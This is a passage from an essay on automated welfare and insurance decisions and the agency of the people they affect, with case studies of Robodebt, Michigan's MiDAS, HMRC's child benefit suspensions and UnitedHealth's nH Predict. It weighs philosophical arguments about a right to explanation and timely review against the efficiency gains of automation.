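Citron's idea of checking such systems without waiting for individual appeals can fail when the inspector depends on the agency for his facts, because he may then be as badly informed as the people it charges. Australia's Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, made such a check when he opened an inquiry into Robodebt on his own initiative. Relying heavily on what the departments told him, he reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the available information, and ministers cited his report against their critics for years. In March 2026, the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford executive summary* found that a senior official had intentionally misled the Ombudsman's office, and that another had misled colleagues preparing the 2015 Cabinet submission. It called both instances serious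 corrupt conduct, cleared the four other people the Commission had investigated, and referred nobody to prosecutors because too little of the evidence would be admissible.

This also complicates the claim that automation was to blame, because people, not software, hid the legal advice and misled the Ombudsman. But automation did replace the officer who would have rung the employer, and it made pursuing 20,000 people a week affordable. On this evidence, automation did take away real protections that recipients had under the earlier system.

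### Ten years of repayments

In May 2020 the government promised to undo debts that relied wholly or partly on averaging. It repaid A$746 million to about 381,000 people, an average of nearly A$2,000 each, and wrote off A$1.751 billion in debts. These totals do not show how many people owed nothing. Some had been overpaid, but the government had not proved by how much.

Compensation took longer. The court approved the first class-action deal, which mainly covered interest, in June 2021, according to the Human Rights Law Centre's *The Federal Court approves a $112 million settlement*. The claimants' lawyers appealed in September 2024, after the commission had uncovered new evidence. The Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025) set out a new deal worth A$548.5 million, including A$475 million in compensation. People had until 6 March 2026 to register or lose their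 claim, so those who did not respond could again lose money. The court approved the deal on 23 June 2026, nearly ten years after the mass letters began, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*. The judgment's opening summary, in the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), calls the scheme a "fiasco in public administration".

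Several of the commission's recommendations address what delayed the challenge. It said staff should not begin or continue collecting a debt while someone disputes it, unless a law expressly allows it. The government should again have only six years to sue for a welfare debt, a limit that Parliament had abolished. The tribunal should publish first-level decisions that matter for other people's cases. Agencies that automate decisions should explain the process in plain language, offer a clear path to review and let independent experts see the rules. The Australian Government accepted all the recommendations, though some only in principle. Progress on a legal framework for automation has been slow, and in March 2026 the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still asking for one in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

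### Michigan's fraud findings

Michigan had already made many of the same mistakes. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using MiDAS, a US$47 million computer system, to decide whether people had claimed benefits fraudulently. MiDAS also reviewed six years of old claims. According to Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, a fault in importing data often led the agency to accuse people without all the information it needed. Bridge Michigan's *Michigan judge approves $20 million settlement for jobless claimants falsely accused* (2024) reported that the state later acknowledged imposing large fines automatically, without anyone double-checking the system's decisions.

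The well-known 93 per cent error rate for MiDAS comes from a state review and covers fraud findings made by the computer system, as the Associated Press (2017) reported. People often apply it to every case from those years, which the evidence does not support. InsuranceNewsNet's *Suit settled over false fraud claims against Michigan's jobless* reported in early 2017 that the state had confirmed more than 20,000 false findings out of about 50,000. That is an error rate of at least 40 per cent, already very high for accusations of fraud, and many cases were still under review.

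Appeals did little to expose the problem. According to Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017), the state auditor found that the agency had not given people proper notice in 2014, so they could not appeal in time. Only 8 per cent of the fraud findings that did reach an appeal were upheld. Open Minds treats this as a 92 per cent error rate, but innocent people are probably more likely to appeal, so the rate among everyone accused could well be lower. Still, losing so many appeals gave the agency good reason to review its other fraud findings.

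The automatic findings continued until August 2015, nearly two years after they began, and the public learned of the 93 per cent figure only in December 2016. A class action filed in 2015 led to a US$20 million settlement, but a judge did not give it final approval until January 2024. Only people whose money the state first took on or after 9 March 2015 could share in it, which excluded those whose money it first took in the system's first 17 months. The AI Incident Database puts the number eligible at about 8,100, out of roughly 40,000 people accused. The settlement averages about US$2,500 per eligible person before legal fees.

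### Child benefit and missing return flights

The British case is much more recent, and HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the tax authority, noticed its mistake far sooner. Parents generally lose child benefit if they move abroad. In August 2025 HMRC began comparing its list of claimants with airline data held by the Home Office and suspending payments to people who appeared to have left the country and not come back. HMRC suspended 23,794 payments, according to the National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026). By April 2026 it had cleared 59 per cent of those claimants, found 38 per cent ineligible and left about 3 per cent undecided.

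The data showed who had booked a flight, not who had left. Some people had cancelled. Others had flown out and come home by ferry or train, or had flown from Belfast and returned through Dublin and across the land border. HMRC knew about several of these gaps. In a 2024 pilot, its staff had first checked payroll records for signs that a person still worked in Britain. HMRC dropped this check for the wider rollout because the experienced staff were not yet available, and managers thought it was too difficult for the temporary workers who replaced them.

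HMRC cleared 5,327 people, more than a third of everyone it had wrongly suspended, when it brought back a simpler version of the check. It had held the evidence all along, yet it had sent many claimants a 14-page letter with 73 questions and asked for bank statements, travel tickets and letters from schools and doctors. Even if claimants know their own lives best, that does not justify asking them to prove something already on file.

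The 59 per cent may be slightly too high, because after the complaints began, HMRC let people confirm by phone that they lived in Britain, without sending documents, and some of those it cleared may not have been eligible. But even in the more careful pilot, 46 per cent of the matches that staff investigated were false alarms. The payroll check caught 527 of these 1,938 false alarms before payments stopped, but the other 1,411 people had their payments suspended.

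HMRC told the auditors that it had not used automated decision-making, because staff had to act before a payment stopped. This is a fair objection to calling the system a runaway algorithm. But staff were opening thousands of cases a week without the main check that could have contradicted the match, so the match largely determined who initially lost money, although people later decided who got it back.

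HMRC noticed the problem around mid-October 2025, after about ten weeks, and stopped opening new cases at the end of that month. Michigan took almost two years to stop. One likely reason is that parents notice at once when a regular payment disappears, whereas many people accused by Michigan or charged under Robodebt were no longer receiving benefits. The HMRC case also got plenty of publicity after the Northern Irish news site The Detail and the *Guardian* broke the story. HMRC then told Parliament that it had cleared 3,673 people by 31 October. The Detail's *'Deeply troubling'* later put the share wrongly targeted at 63 per cent, which is about four times as many people as HMRC had cleared by that date.

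Even ten weeks was long enough to do a lot of harm, because HMRC had begun opening cases much faster. It opened about 2,000 in the first seven weeks and then 5,240 in a single week in late October. Claimants had a month to reply, so the replies to the first big batch fell due just as the batches were getting much bigger. By the weekly figures, roughly 10,200 of the suspensions came in or after the week of 13 October, when the problem was becoming obvious. If 59 per cent of those were wrong too, about 6,000 families wrongly lost their payments after the warning signs had appeared. Wiener's bottle factory had the same problem, because it made too many bottles before its owner learned that production should stop.

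HMRC backdated the payments it restored. By April 2026 it had also paid £3,200 in compensation, shared among 51 people.

### How much harm does a delay do?

A rough estimate of the total harm is

harm = (*N* × *e* × *h* × *T*) + *R*,

where *N* is the number of decisions, *e* the share that are wrong, *h* the harm each wrong decision does per day, *T* the average number of days until correction, and *R* the harm that no correction can reverse. For the British suspensions, *N* × *e* is 14,156 people. Child benefit for one child is about £27 a week, so *h* is about £3.86 a day. HMRC could not tell the auditors how long people waited on average, but if it was 40 days, families went without

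14,156 × 3.86 × 40 ≈ £2.2 million

in total. They got that money back eventually. The estimate is too low for families with more children, and it counts a pound as the same loss for everybody. A family with savings may hardly notice a missing £27, while another family has to borrow to buy food. It also leaves out the evenings people spent on 73 questions.

The formula multiplies the rate of decisions by the time taken to correct errors, so an office that decides faster and corrects more slowly does far more damage than either change would alone. The table uses Robodebt's pace of about 20,000 cases a year before automation and 20,000 a week after it. The 20 per cent error rate and the waiting times are invented. The last column shows how many people would be living with a wrong decision at any one time, once that number had stabilised.

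| Who handles the cases | Cases per week | Wrong per week | Weeks to correct | People affected at any time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Officers | 385 | 77 | 10 | 770 |
| Officers | 385 | 77 | 50 | 3,850 |
| Software | 20,000 | 4,000 | 10 | 40,000 |
| Software | 20,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 200,000 |

The software in this example is as accurate as the officers, but it does about 260 times as much harm because it issues 52 times as many decisions and people wait five times as long. An agency that defends its system by saying that human officers make just as many mistakes per case therefore overlooks most of the harm.

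The waiting time also depends on the number of decisions. Suppose a tribunal can hear 100 appeals a week and one in 20 wrongly treated people appeals. The officers' mistakes would produce about four appeals a week, which the tribunal could hear at once. The software's would produce 200, so the backlog would grow by 100 every week. After a year 5,200 people would be waiting, and anyone joining the queue would wait another year. The 19 in 20 who did not appeal would have to wait until somebody noticed the pattern and the office agreed to fix it for everyone, which for Robodebt took until 2020.

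*R* is the hardest part to estimate. It includes the loss of homes, jobs and relationships, and sometimes lives. According to The Daily Aus' *'Crude and cruel'*, the Royal Commission identified at least three suicides that appeared to result from Robodebt notices, and Holmes was confident that there had been others. Such losses can't sensibly be expressed as a daily rate. *R* also doesn't shrink steadily as an office gets faster, since a hearing on day 45 would also have been too late to save Marta's flat.

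Keeping up payments during a dispute, as Marta's office could have done, lowers *h* and is often cheaper than lowering *T*. When HMRC restarted its checks in March 2026, it began giving people a month to reply before suspending anything. If it had done so from the beginning, it would have paid the 9,010 ineligible claimants for an extra month, at a cost of about £1 million if each had one child, or £1.8 million if each had two. It might have recovered some of that money, and it estimates that the first rollout saved £60 million. The 14,156 people it later cleared would have had a month to sort things out while still being paid.

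The new procedure still depends on people opening the letter. If they don't reply within a month, HMRC suspends the payment. After another month without a reply, it ends their claim. HMRC now checks payroll records first, which should spare many people with ordinary jobs, but a self-employed mother who has moved house could still lose her benefit without knowing that HMRC had written to her.

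## Does a late or missing answer take away agency?

Most of the people in the cases so far could complain that the decisions were wrong. Robodebt charged people for money they didn't owe, and HMRC stopped payments to parents who had never left the country. If these people would have had no complaint about correct decisions, then critics who talk about agency are really objecting to mistakes, and more accurate software would resolve their objection.

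The difference between the two complaints is clear when a decision is correct but nobody ever explains it. Ines claims the same housing benefit as Marta, €300 a month. The office stops it in any month when a claimant earns more than €600, but has never told claimants about this limit. Ines normally earns €500, but in March she works extra shifts and earns €900. The software stops her payment for that month, and she gets the same one-line letter as Marta. She never learns why the money stopped, though she covers the rent from her extra wages and has lost nothing she was entitled to.

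Someone who cares only about accuracy has nothing to object to in Ines's case. Huang and Grote (2026), in *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability*, describe the standard way of showing that a statistical model is reliable, which is to measure how well it predicts cases with known outcomes. This doesn't require anyone to understand the model. An auditor who checked 10,000 of the office's decisions this way would count Ines's as a success. Philosophers have offered at least four accounts of what she may have lost anyway, which also differ on how late an answer can come and still help her.

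### Planning next month

In April Ines's employer offers her another shift, worth €250. If she takes it, she will earn €750 and lose the benefit. If she refuses, she will earn €500 and keep the €300 benefit, which leaves her €50 better off. She can't work this out without knowing the limit. She might take the shift and end up poorer, or guess that extra work caused the trouble in March and refuse all overtime, including an €80 shift that would not have reduced her benefit.

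Suresh Venkatasubramanian and Mark Alfano based an account of agency on this sort of planning in 2020. As Huang and Grote summarise it, people can plan their lives only in a society that is regular enough to predict, that they can understand, and that lets them correct mistakes. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano value recourse so highly because someone who knows how to avoid a refusal can reach her goal on purpose rather than by luck, and can then pursue the other goals that depend on it.

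On this account, Ines has lost some agency even though the office was right. How much she has lost depends on her future. If she is about to emigrate and will never claim again, not knowing the limit doesn't disrupt her plans. Ines needs the answer by the day she must accept or refuse the shift, which is a different deadline from *H*, the time until irreversible harm. An explanation in June would help her decide about July's overtime but would come too late for April's.

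She needs to know the rule to plan, and the office could have told her the rule before the software decided anything about her. If an office publishes clear conditions in advance and corrects its mistakes, it can protect much of people's ability to plan without explaining individual decisions. This is much harder when the decisions come from a statistical model with no rule that people can read.

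### Speaking up for yourself

In *The Right to Explanation*, Kate Vredenburgh (2022) defends a broader interest in what she calls informed self-advocacy, which is the ability to have a say in what the rules are, adjust one's behaviour to the existing rules, and get decision-makers to correct mistakes or unfairness. Her example of someone who can do none of these is Josef K. in Kafka's *The Trial*. The authorities arrest and eventually execute him without ever telling him the charge.

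Vredenburgh limits her argument to institutions that have power over people who can't reasonably avoid them. These include private ones that control important goods, such as credit. The argument about Marta needed a similar limit.

She also argues that evidence of unfairness is no substitute for an explanation. Kyle Behm applied for several low-skilled jobs that required personality tests, and every employer rejected him. A friend told him he had scored "red", the lowest result. His father, a retired lawyer, saw that the tests might discriminate against people with bipolar disorder, which Behm had, and filed a complaint. Most applicants who knew their score but had no lawyer in the family would probably have done nothing, because they wouldn't have known what the score was supposed to measure or whether employers should be using it.

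The lack of an explanation affects Ines too, even though nobody made a mistake in her case. She and Marta hold identical letters, and neither can tell whose suspension is wrong. Ines may spend months on an appeal that is bound to fail, while Marta may give up on one that she would win. Vredenburgh points out that an appeals process is useless to people who don't know whether to appeal. An office therefore can't restrict its explanations to the people it has treated wrongly, since neither it nor they know who those people are.

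Vredenburgh writes more about what an explanation should contain than about when it should arrive, but each of the three abilities has its own deadline. People have to comment on a rule before the government adopts it, adjust their behaviour before they act, and object to a mistake before it does lasting damage. In her Robodebt example, she says that once campaigners had publicised the averaging method, people could correct their debts without any details about how the department had handled their own case. That supports her view that a general description of the rule is often enough. However, many people had already paid by the time they could have learned about the averaging method.

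### Reasons as a form of respect

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2020) argue in *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* that the use of a secret COMPAS score wronged Eric Loomis, even though it is hard to say that the score harmed him, since he plausibly would have received the same sentence without it. They give two grounds for this.

Practical agency is the ability to act on one's values. Loomis needed to know how COMPAS had scored him to decide well whether to appeal, on what grounds, and whether to campaign against the tool. Cognitive agency is the ability to understand the important parts of one's own life. Here Rubel and his co-authors build on the philosopher Thomas Hill, who argued that even a kind lie that changes nothing you do is an affront to your autonomy, because it stops you from seeing your situation as it is. They argue that withholding information can have the same effect.

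The verdict on the test case is clearest under this account: the office wronged Ines even if she is leaving the country and could do nothing with the answer. Sarid and Ben-Zvi (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Re-Enchantment of the Administrative State*, reach a similar view about government agencies. They argue that giving adequate reasons is part of respecting a person's agency, so relying on an algorithm that nobody can explain always involves some moral loss. They add that the loss may be small, and that other considerations, usually the algorithm's efficiency, can outweigh it.

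But disrespecting someone's agency is different from reducing it. If Ines shrugs and gets on with her life, she can still do almost everything she could do before. The office has acted as though her ability to understand and answer reasons didn't matter, but she still has that ability. So cognitive agency better supports the claim that the office wronged her than the claim that it undermined her agency. Years of such treatment might wear people down, but that is a psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

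An explanation is not always enough to show respect. Teresa Wagner, a physical education teacher in Tennessee, missed a bonus because of her school's test results. The state required schools to rate teachers partly on test results, and her subject had no test, so her rating included the average for the whole school. That average fell from the best possible score to the worst, while observers still rated her own lessons excellent. Wagner knew why her rating had dropped, but Rubel and colleagues argue that the system still wronged her because no teacher could reasonably endorse it. It measured her teaching badly and held her responsible for other people's work, and a good deal depended on the rating.

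A late explanation does more good on this account than it does for planning. Somebody who learns after four years that her Robodebt was false can stop believing that she cheated the state, although this doesn't undo the years she spent believing it. Rubel and colleagues similarly say that the Houston teachers might keep some of their self-worth if they knew that the scores behind the dismissals were flawed.

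### Power without a check

The fourth account comes from the political philosopher Philip Pettit, who argues that people are unfree if someone else can interfere in their lives at will, even if that person never does. A slave, for example, is unfree even if the master is kind. The office stopped Ines's payment for a good reason, but it could have stopped it for a bad one and sent the same letter. On this account, the office being right this time doesn't make her any freer.

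The philosopher Seth Lazar argues that, with rare exceptions, the powerful can act legitimately only if they can adequately explain their decisions to the people on whose behalf, or by whose permission, they act. For a benefit office, those people are the public, including Ines.

But explaining a decision does not by itself limit anyone's power. If the office told Ines everything but no one could overrule it, she would be just as dependent on it as before. An independent body that checked every suspension in advance would restrain the office even if Ines never read its findings. So on this account, the office's power needs an effective check, and explanations matter mainly because they make checking easier.

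It is also the account on which delay does the most damage. For 90 days, until somebody with authority looks at Marta's case, the office has unchecked power over whether she can pay her rent. A later review can still deter mistakes, since an office that expects to pay compensation for them will probably make fewer. But compensation as small as HMRC has paid is unlikely to deter anyone.

The account has a weakness as an argument against automation, because officials with paper files had the same sort of power over claimants. Automation makes this worse only where it removes a check or puts more people under the same unchecked power, and Robodebt did both.

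These accounts only partly support premise 4 of the original argument, that agency requires being able to respond to the reasons for a decision before it takes effect. For planning, the answer must come before the next choice that depends on it, which may be long after the decision takes effect. Respecting someone requires giving her reasons, but not by a firm deadline. Pettit's kind of freedom requires a timely check, which somebody else may carry out. A more defensible premise is that a person loses agency when an institution she can't avoid makes a serious decision about her, and neither she nor anyone acting for her can find out whether it is right and get it changed before it does irreversible harm. This premise describes Marta's case, while Ines loses less, because she only plans badly for a while and goes without reasons that the office owed her.

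### The threat of algocracy

Voters can also lose the ability to question how the state makes decisions. In *The Threat of Algocracy*, John Danaher (2016) uses "algocracy" to mean a system of government in which algorithms collect and organise the data behind decisions, and so limit how people can take part in those decisions. He intends the word to be neutral and does not mean that computers seize power.

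His model is an argument that the philosopher David Estlund set out about "epistocracy", or rule by those who know best:

1. Some outcomes are better than others regardless of how people arrive at them, and the legitimacy of a public decision procedure depends on reaching those outcomes.
2. In any society, some people are better than others at recognising those outcomes.
3. If there are such people, procedures are more likely to be legitimate if those people have all or most of the power to decide.
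4. So procedures are more likely to be legitimate if power lies with an elite of the knowledgeable.

Estlund presents this as a threat because anyone who judges government purely by results seems committed to it. He rejects the conclusion because he thinks a procedure is legitimate only if the government can also justify it to people with reasons they can understand. Experts may not be able to give such reasons, for instance if they know more than they can put into words.

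In Danaher's version, software takes the place of the experts. Officials adopt a system because it is faster or more accurate than they are, and gradually come to defer to it even though they can't follow how it works. He argues that legitimate procedures must allow people to take part in them and understand them, and that growing reliance on algocratic systems threatens legitimacy by limiting both. He calls this a threat because it can develop without people noticing, even when they had good reasons for adopting each system. He also thinks that results matter, so a loss of participation may sometimes be worth accepting.

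Danaher illustrates the second step with Amazon warehouses, where software assigns each item to whichever shelf has space, so unrelated products end up side by side. The workers know that the purpose is efficiency, but they can't find anything without the software. He thinks that knowing the purpose is not enough when the state uses force. A taxpayer who learns only that a program picks out likely tax evaders cannot examine the factors it relies on. He asks for an explanation that covers more than the general rationale but not every technical detail.

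It isn't clear where the line falls between those two. If the requirement is demanding, government failed it long before computers, because few citizens could explain how their tax office chose whom to audit. Danaher accepts that people already defer to experts a great deal. He sees this as a compromise society should overcome if it can, and worries that data-mining may widen the gap between experts and everyone else.

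He considers two responses and doubts both. The first, resistance, would mean blocking and dismantling algocratic systems. But the technology is already widespread, often unnoticed, and removing it would mean losing benefits such as catching more tax evasion with few staff.

Accommodation would mean keeping the systems and finding some way for people to stay involved, and he examines four proposals:

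- Human review runs into a dilemma. If the system is too complex, nobody can review it, and if experts can review it, the public has to defer to them, which is Estlund's problem again.
- Drugs or implants might improve people's thinking. Danaher had suggested this himself in 2013, but he now argues that modest improvements would not help anyone understand a system with billions of data points.
- Citizens might record and monitor officials in return. This would give them more data but no better understanding of it.
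- Each citizen might have an algorithm of her own to help her understand the others. She would have to trust whoever built it. Danaher also points to the human-computer chess teams of the time, in which being a top player could be a handicap because such players were too inclined to second-guess the machine. Someone who does best by deferring to her assistant hasn't really regained a part in the decision.

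Chatbots have since made the last idea easy to carry out, and Ines could ask one about her letter today. But a single line saying that she no longer meets the conditions gives the chatbot very little information.

Danaher concludes, without much optimism, that the most workable answer may be some combination of review and enhancement. Robodebt and the Arkansas case give some grounds for more hope, because people could have understood both Robodebt's arithmetic and the Arkansas code. These cases fit Danaher's argument, since he lists secrecy among the causes of opacity, but disclosure would have solved much of the problem without enhancements such as implants.

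The public's loss is also more gradual than Marta's. Danaher expects offices to start with systems that are fairly easy to follow and build on them until nobody understands the whole, and by then it is very hard to go back. Sarid and Ben-Zvi describe a similar long-term danger. The sociologist Max Weber used the term "disenchantment" for the process by which more of the world becomes open to explanation, and modern bureaucracy is part of that process. Sarid and Ben-Zvi warn that if governments base more decisions on predictions nobody can explain, people may come to understand less of public life, even if the predictions are accurate. They don't claim to have measured this effect.

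### Opacity and the rights behind it

In the strongest reply to Danaher, *The root of algocratic illegitimacy*, Volkov (2025) accepts that opaque government can be illegitimate but argues that opacity takes away legitimacy only when it leads to violations of the public's rights or of obligations owed to the public. He adds that algorithmic decision-makers do not seem to be subject to those obligations in the relevant sense. The usual standards of legitimacy therefore apply to them with less force, and critics need new arguments.

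His first point is persuasive. It means that a critic of Marta's office should name the right that the office violated, such as the right to a hearing before she loses her home, and show how opacity contributed. *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) similarly argues that critics of automated decisions often appeal to legitimacy without engaging with what political philosophers have written about it.

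The second point seems to fit a society that algorithms govern, but Danaher is describing offices that use algorithms. A benefit office keeps all of its obligations when it buys software. If the software can't have duties, that is a reason to hold the office more firmly to its obligations.

### Is there a right to an explanation?

Vredenburgh accepts that people may not have a right to explanations, even if explanations are valuable, because a right imposes burdens on others. On her view, a right has to protect an important and widespread interest from a real threat, do so better than the alternatives, and impose only tolerable burdens.

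Taylor (2023), in *Explanation and the Right to Explanation*, doubts that a right to explanation can meet this standard. She treats an explanation as an account of what made a difference to the decision, in as much detail as the person asking needs. Someone refused a mortgage may only need to know that her short loan history counted against her. But to judge whether the refusal was fair, she also needs to know why loan history counts, since the bank may see it as a sign of responsible borrowing or just of wealth.

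Taylor raises three problems. First, complex systems may not yield this information. Second, some people need the reasons behind a decision, and software has none. Third, the right would require far more openness than anyone ever demanded of bank managers or actuaries, though whether human decisions are less opaque is a separate dispute. She suggests judging automated systems by their outcomes instead. If a system consistently favours the rich, that is enough reason to act, however the system works internally.

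The first problem hardly affects Ines, because the explanation she needs is only that €900 is more than €600. The second problem is that the software has no reasons for the limit, but the people who set it presumably had some, and the office can be made to find out what they were and tell her. Taylor accepts that an algorithm may reflect the reasons of the institution using it, but objects that institutions often hide their reasons too. That seems a better argument for making institutions disclose their reasons than for giving up on explanations.

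Vredenburgh answers the third problem by asking less of decision-makers. They would owe people a general description of the rules and the main reasons for them, along with free help from experts such as caseworkers. They wouldn't owe everyone a detailed personal account, and when little is at stake they would owe nothing. She points out that American lenders already have to give the principal reasons for refusing credit, which suggests that the burden is tolerable.

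Judging outcomes also happens late, because an auditor can see a pattern only after the system has made many decisions, and by then many people have lived with the results. Nor can Marta learn from a pattern whether she is one of the mistakes. But a pattern can reveal unfairness that no single claimant could notice, so it is worth having both outcome audits and answers for individuals. Taylor herself says it is unclear how well a focus on outcomes would protect individual autonomy.

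Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, make a different objection. They accept that an explanation is sometimes the only way to achieve something important, such as catching an unjustified decision about one person, but they think such cases are too rare and scattered to support a general right. They also see no good reason to demand more justification for automated decisions than for comparable decisions elsewhere in public policy.

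The documented cases offer them some support. Robodebt's basic flaw was legal, and the government could have avoided the scheme by listening to its own lawyers, without explaining anything to anyone. But in Arkansas, the error in Ethel Jacobs's care hours was discovered only when the algorithm's designer worked through her case by hand. It is also hard to know how rare such errors are, because undetected ones aren't counted.

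Rarity may be the wrong test anyway. Most defendants might get the same verdict without seeing the evidence against them. Courts still let all of them see it, partly because no one knows in advance whose verdict would change.

Grant, Behrends and Basl (2023) defend transparency differently in *What we owe to decision-subjects*. They argue that decision-makers owe people duties of consideration, which concern both what the decision-makers know and how they act on it, and that using automated systems sometimes violates these duties. Decision-makers therefore have a strong, though not necessarily conclusive, reason to avoid opaque systems. On one natural reading, an office that can't tell whether its software used the right person's earnings hasn't given Marta's case proper consideration, whatever it writes to her.

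A right to a detailed personal explanation of every automated decision is therefore hard to defend. A narrower right is easier to defend against these objections. Under it, an institution that people can't avoid would have to tell them the rule and the facts it used to make a serious decision. Ines would have received two numbers. Marta would have seen immediately that the earnings weren't hers, but she would still have needed someone to act on that by day 14.

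### Feeling in control

People can feel in control when they have no control, or feel they have none when they do. Psychologists call the feeling of causing what happens the sense of agency. In a 2012 experiment, Bruno Berberian and colleagues had people supervise a simulated aircraft at different levels of automation. As one measure, participants estimated the time between an action and its effect, which people tend to judge as shorter when they feel they caused the effect. Their sense of agency fell as automation increased. This result is about operators, so it applies more to Marta's caseworker than to Marta.

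Research on people subject to automated decisions shows that feeling in control is an unreliable sign of having control. Kristen Vaccaro and colleagues found in 2018 that people were more satisfied with a social media feed when it came with control settings, whether or not the settings worked. In a 2020 experiment on social media moderation, Vaccaro and colleagues tested several ways to appeal against a decision, and none made people feel more in control than having no appeal. Social media is very different from housing benefit, but both findings count against using satisfaction surveys to decide whether claimants have lost agency.

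Danaher borrows the writer Evgeny Morozov's phrase "invisible barbed wire" to describe the situation of people who believe a system is improving their lives and increasing their autonomy but have no clear idea how it works. They don't complain, because they don't notice what they can no longer do. A better test of control than how people feel is whether a person with a good objection could have changed the result. Suppose that on day 1 the office gave Marta a friendly adviser who listened carefully and promised to pass everything on, but kept the hearing on day 90 and the payment suspended. She might feel much more in control but would still lose the flat. If the office instead kept paying her until the hearing and never answered the phone, she might feel helpless for three months, but she would still have her home when the tribunal heard her objection.

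## Do savings of time and money justify the delegation?

Slow decisions harm people too. Suppose the office had needed 60 days to approve Marta's first claim because every claim had to wait for a caseworker. She would have had no money for the rent on day 14 and might never have got the flat. If software had approved her claim on day 1, she would have had a home and could have planned around it.

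Real queues can be far worse. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, reported in 2020 that over a 12-year period, 109,725 people had died while waiting for a final decision on their disability benefit appeals. It did not claim that the delays caused these deaths, but any decision would have come too late for the applicants to use.

The best argument for automation is partly about agency, because a quick approval gives people options they would otherwise have had to wait for. Money saved on processing can also pay for more benefits or more time on difficult cases. Critics who count only the people harmed by automated decisions leave out everyone a slower office would have kept waiting. But the argument works only if the software decides about as well as the staff did, and the savings help claimants only if the government spends them on claimants.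 The Australian government, for example, adopted Robodebt to cut its spending on benefits.

### Breast scans and bail

Some of the best evidence comes from medicine. In MASAI, a Swedish trial led by the radiologist Kristina Lång, researchers randomly assigned more than 100,000 women to one of two ways of reading their mammograms. In one group, two radiologists read every scan, as usual. In the other, software first rated the scans for risk, then two radiologists read the riskiest and one read the rest. In results published in 2025, the second method found 29 per cent more cancers and cut the radiologists' reading by 44 per cent, with a similar rate of false alarms. Because a radiologist still read every scan, the trial supports using software to decide where experts should look hardest, but it is not evidence for letting software refuse treatment.

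The best-known evidence on public decisions is a simulation in *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions* (2018), by Jon Kleinberg and colleagues, based on arrests in New York City from 2008 to 2013. State law required judges to base bail decisions on the risk that a defendant would miss court, so the researchers trained a model to predict that risk from the charge and the defendant's record. They estimated that jailing the defendants with the highest predicted risk would have reduced missed court dates (which the study calls "crime") by up to 24.7 per cent, with the same number of people in jail. Alternatively, they estimated that the city could have jailed up to 41.9 per cent fewer people without any more missed court dates.

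Such estimates are difficult because nobody knows whether a jailed defendant would have come to court. The researchers partly got around this because cases reached judges more or less at random, and some judges were more lenient than others. They started with the people whom lenient judges had released, whose behaviour is on record. The model selected more of them to jail until the total matched the number jailed by a strict judge, and the researchers compared the results with the strict judge's.

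That test is a clever way to check which additional defendants to jail, but it shows less directly what would happen if the city released people whom even lenient judges had jailed. The researchers had to assume that these people would behave like released defendants with similar records, although the judge may have seen something in court that the records lack.

A simulation also cannot show what judges would do with the scores. Kentucky has required its judges to consider a risk score since 2011. The law professor Megan Stevenson found in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018) that releases rose only slightly and that the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and new offences increased. Some mistakes stay hidden even in a real courtroom, because a man who is kept in jail after the model wrongly rates him as high risk cannot show that he would have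 come back.

### When should the nursing care stop?

Medicare is the US government's health insurance for people over 65 and some disabled people. About half of them get it through private plans, known as Medicare Advantage, which are sold by UnitedHealth and other companies. Some patients leave hospital too weak to go home and spend weeks in a skilled nursing facility. Staff at naviHealth, a UnitedHealth subsidiary, use software called nH Predict when they review whether the insurer should keep paying for these stays.

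According to UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026), the software estimates how long a patient will stay, how much she will recover, how much therapy and help she will need, and where similar patients went afterwards. Medicare, however, covers a stay if, among other things, the patient needs daily skilled care that in practice only a skilled nursing facility can provide. The length of similar patients' stays is relevant to that question but can't settle it, since a patient whose wound heals slowly may need more time than most. The estimate is therefore a measurable proxy for the patient's actual need for care.

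Patients and families of deceased patients sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, claiming it had used nH Predict in place of doctors to cut off care. They alleged that patients win more than 90 per cent of appeals against these denials, but only about 0.2 per cent of policyholders appeal. No court has tested either figure and, as with Michigan's fraud findings, the success rate on appeal doesn't reliably show how many of the unappealed denials were wrong.

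UnitedHealth Group replies that it doesn't use nH Predict to deny care. Its roughly 2,000 care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve a stay but not refuse one. Only its medical directors, about 122 doctors, can refuse, and the company says they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the software. But it also says coordinators use the software to help choose when to check whether a patient still needs to be there, though they make the final choice. The software can therefore affect how soon someone considers ending a patient's care.

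In February 2025 a judge dismissed most of the claims in the lawsuit because federal Medicare law overrides them. The remaining dispute is about a contract. UnitedHealth had promised that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" would make the decisions, and the plaintiffs say that software made them. The lawsuit therefore won't settle whether any of these patients needed more care. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order* (2026) of 9 March requires the company to hand over documents about the software's purpose, how it works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' judgement. The company may withhold the source code, data and rules.

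The same order cites a Senate investigation that found UnitedHealth's denial rate for post-hospital care more than doubled after the company began using naviHealth and nH Predict in 2019. The increase suggests the software led to more denials, but naviHealth also brought its own staff and procedures, so the size of the increase doesn't measure the software's effect alone.

In *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order*, magistrate judge Elkins (2026) gave the plaintiffs until 31 December 2026 to ask for permission to sue on behalf of everyone affected, and expects the case to be ready for trial around 6 December 2027. In August 2026 the two sides were still arguing over whether UnitedHealth could add a new defence. *Plaintiffs' Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants' Motion for Leave* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2026) proposes, as one measure of damages, the amount by which people overpaid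 for their insurance. That could compensate policyholders, but three of the eight named plaintiffs are already the estates of people who have died.

### A quarter of the savings from each refusal

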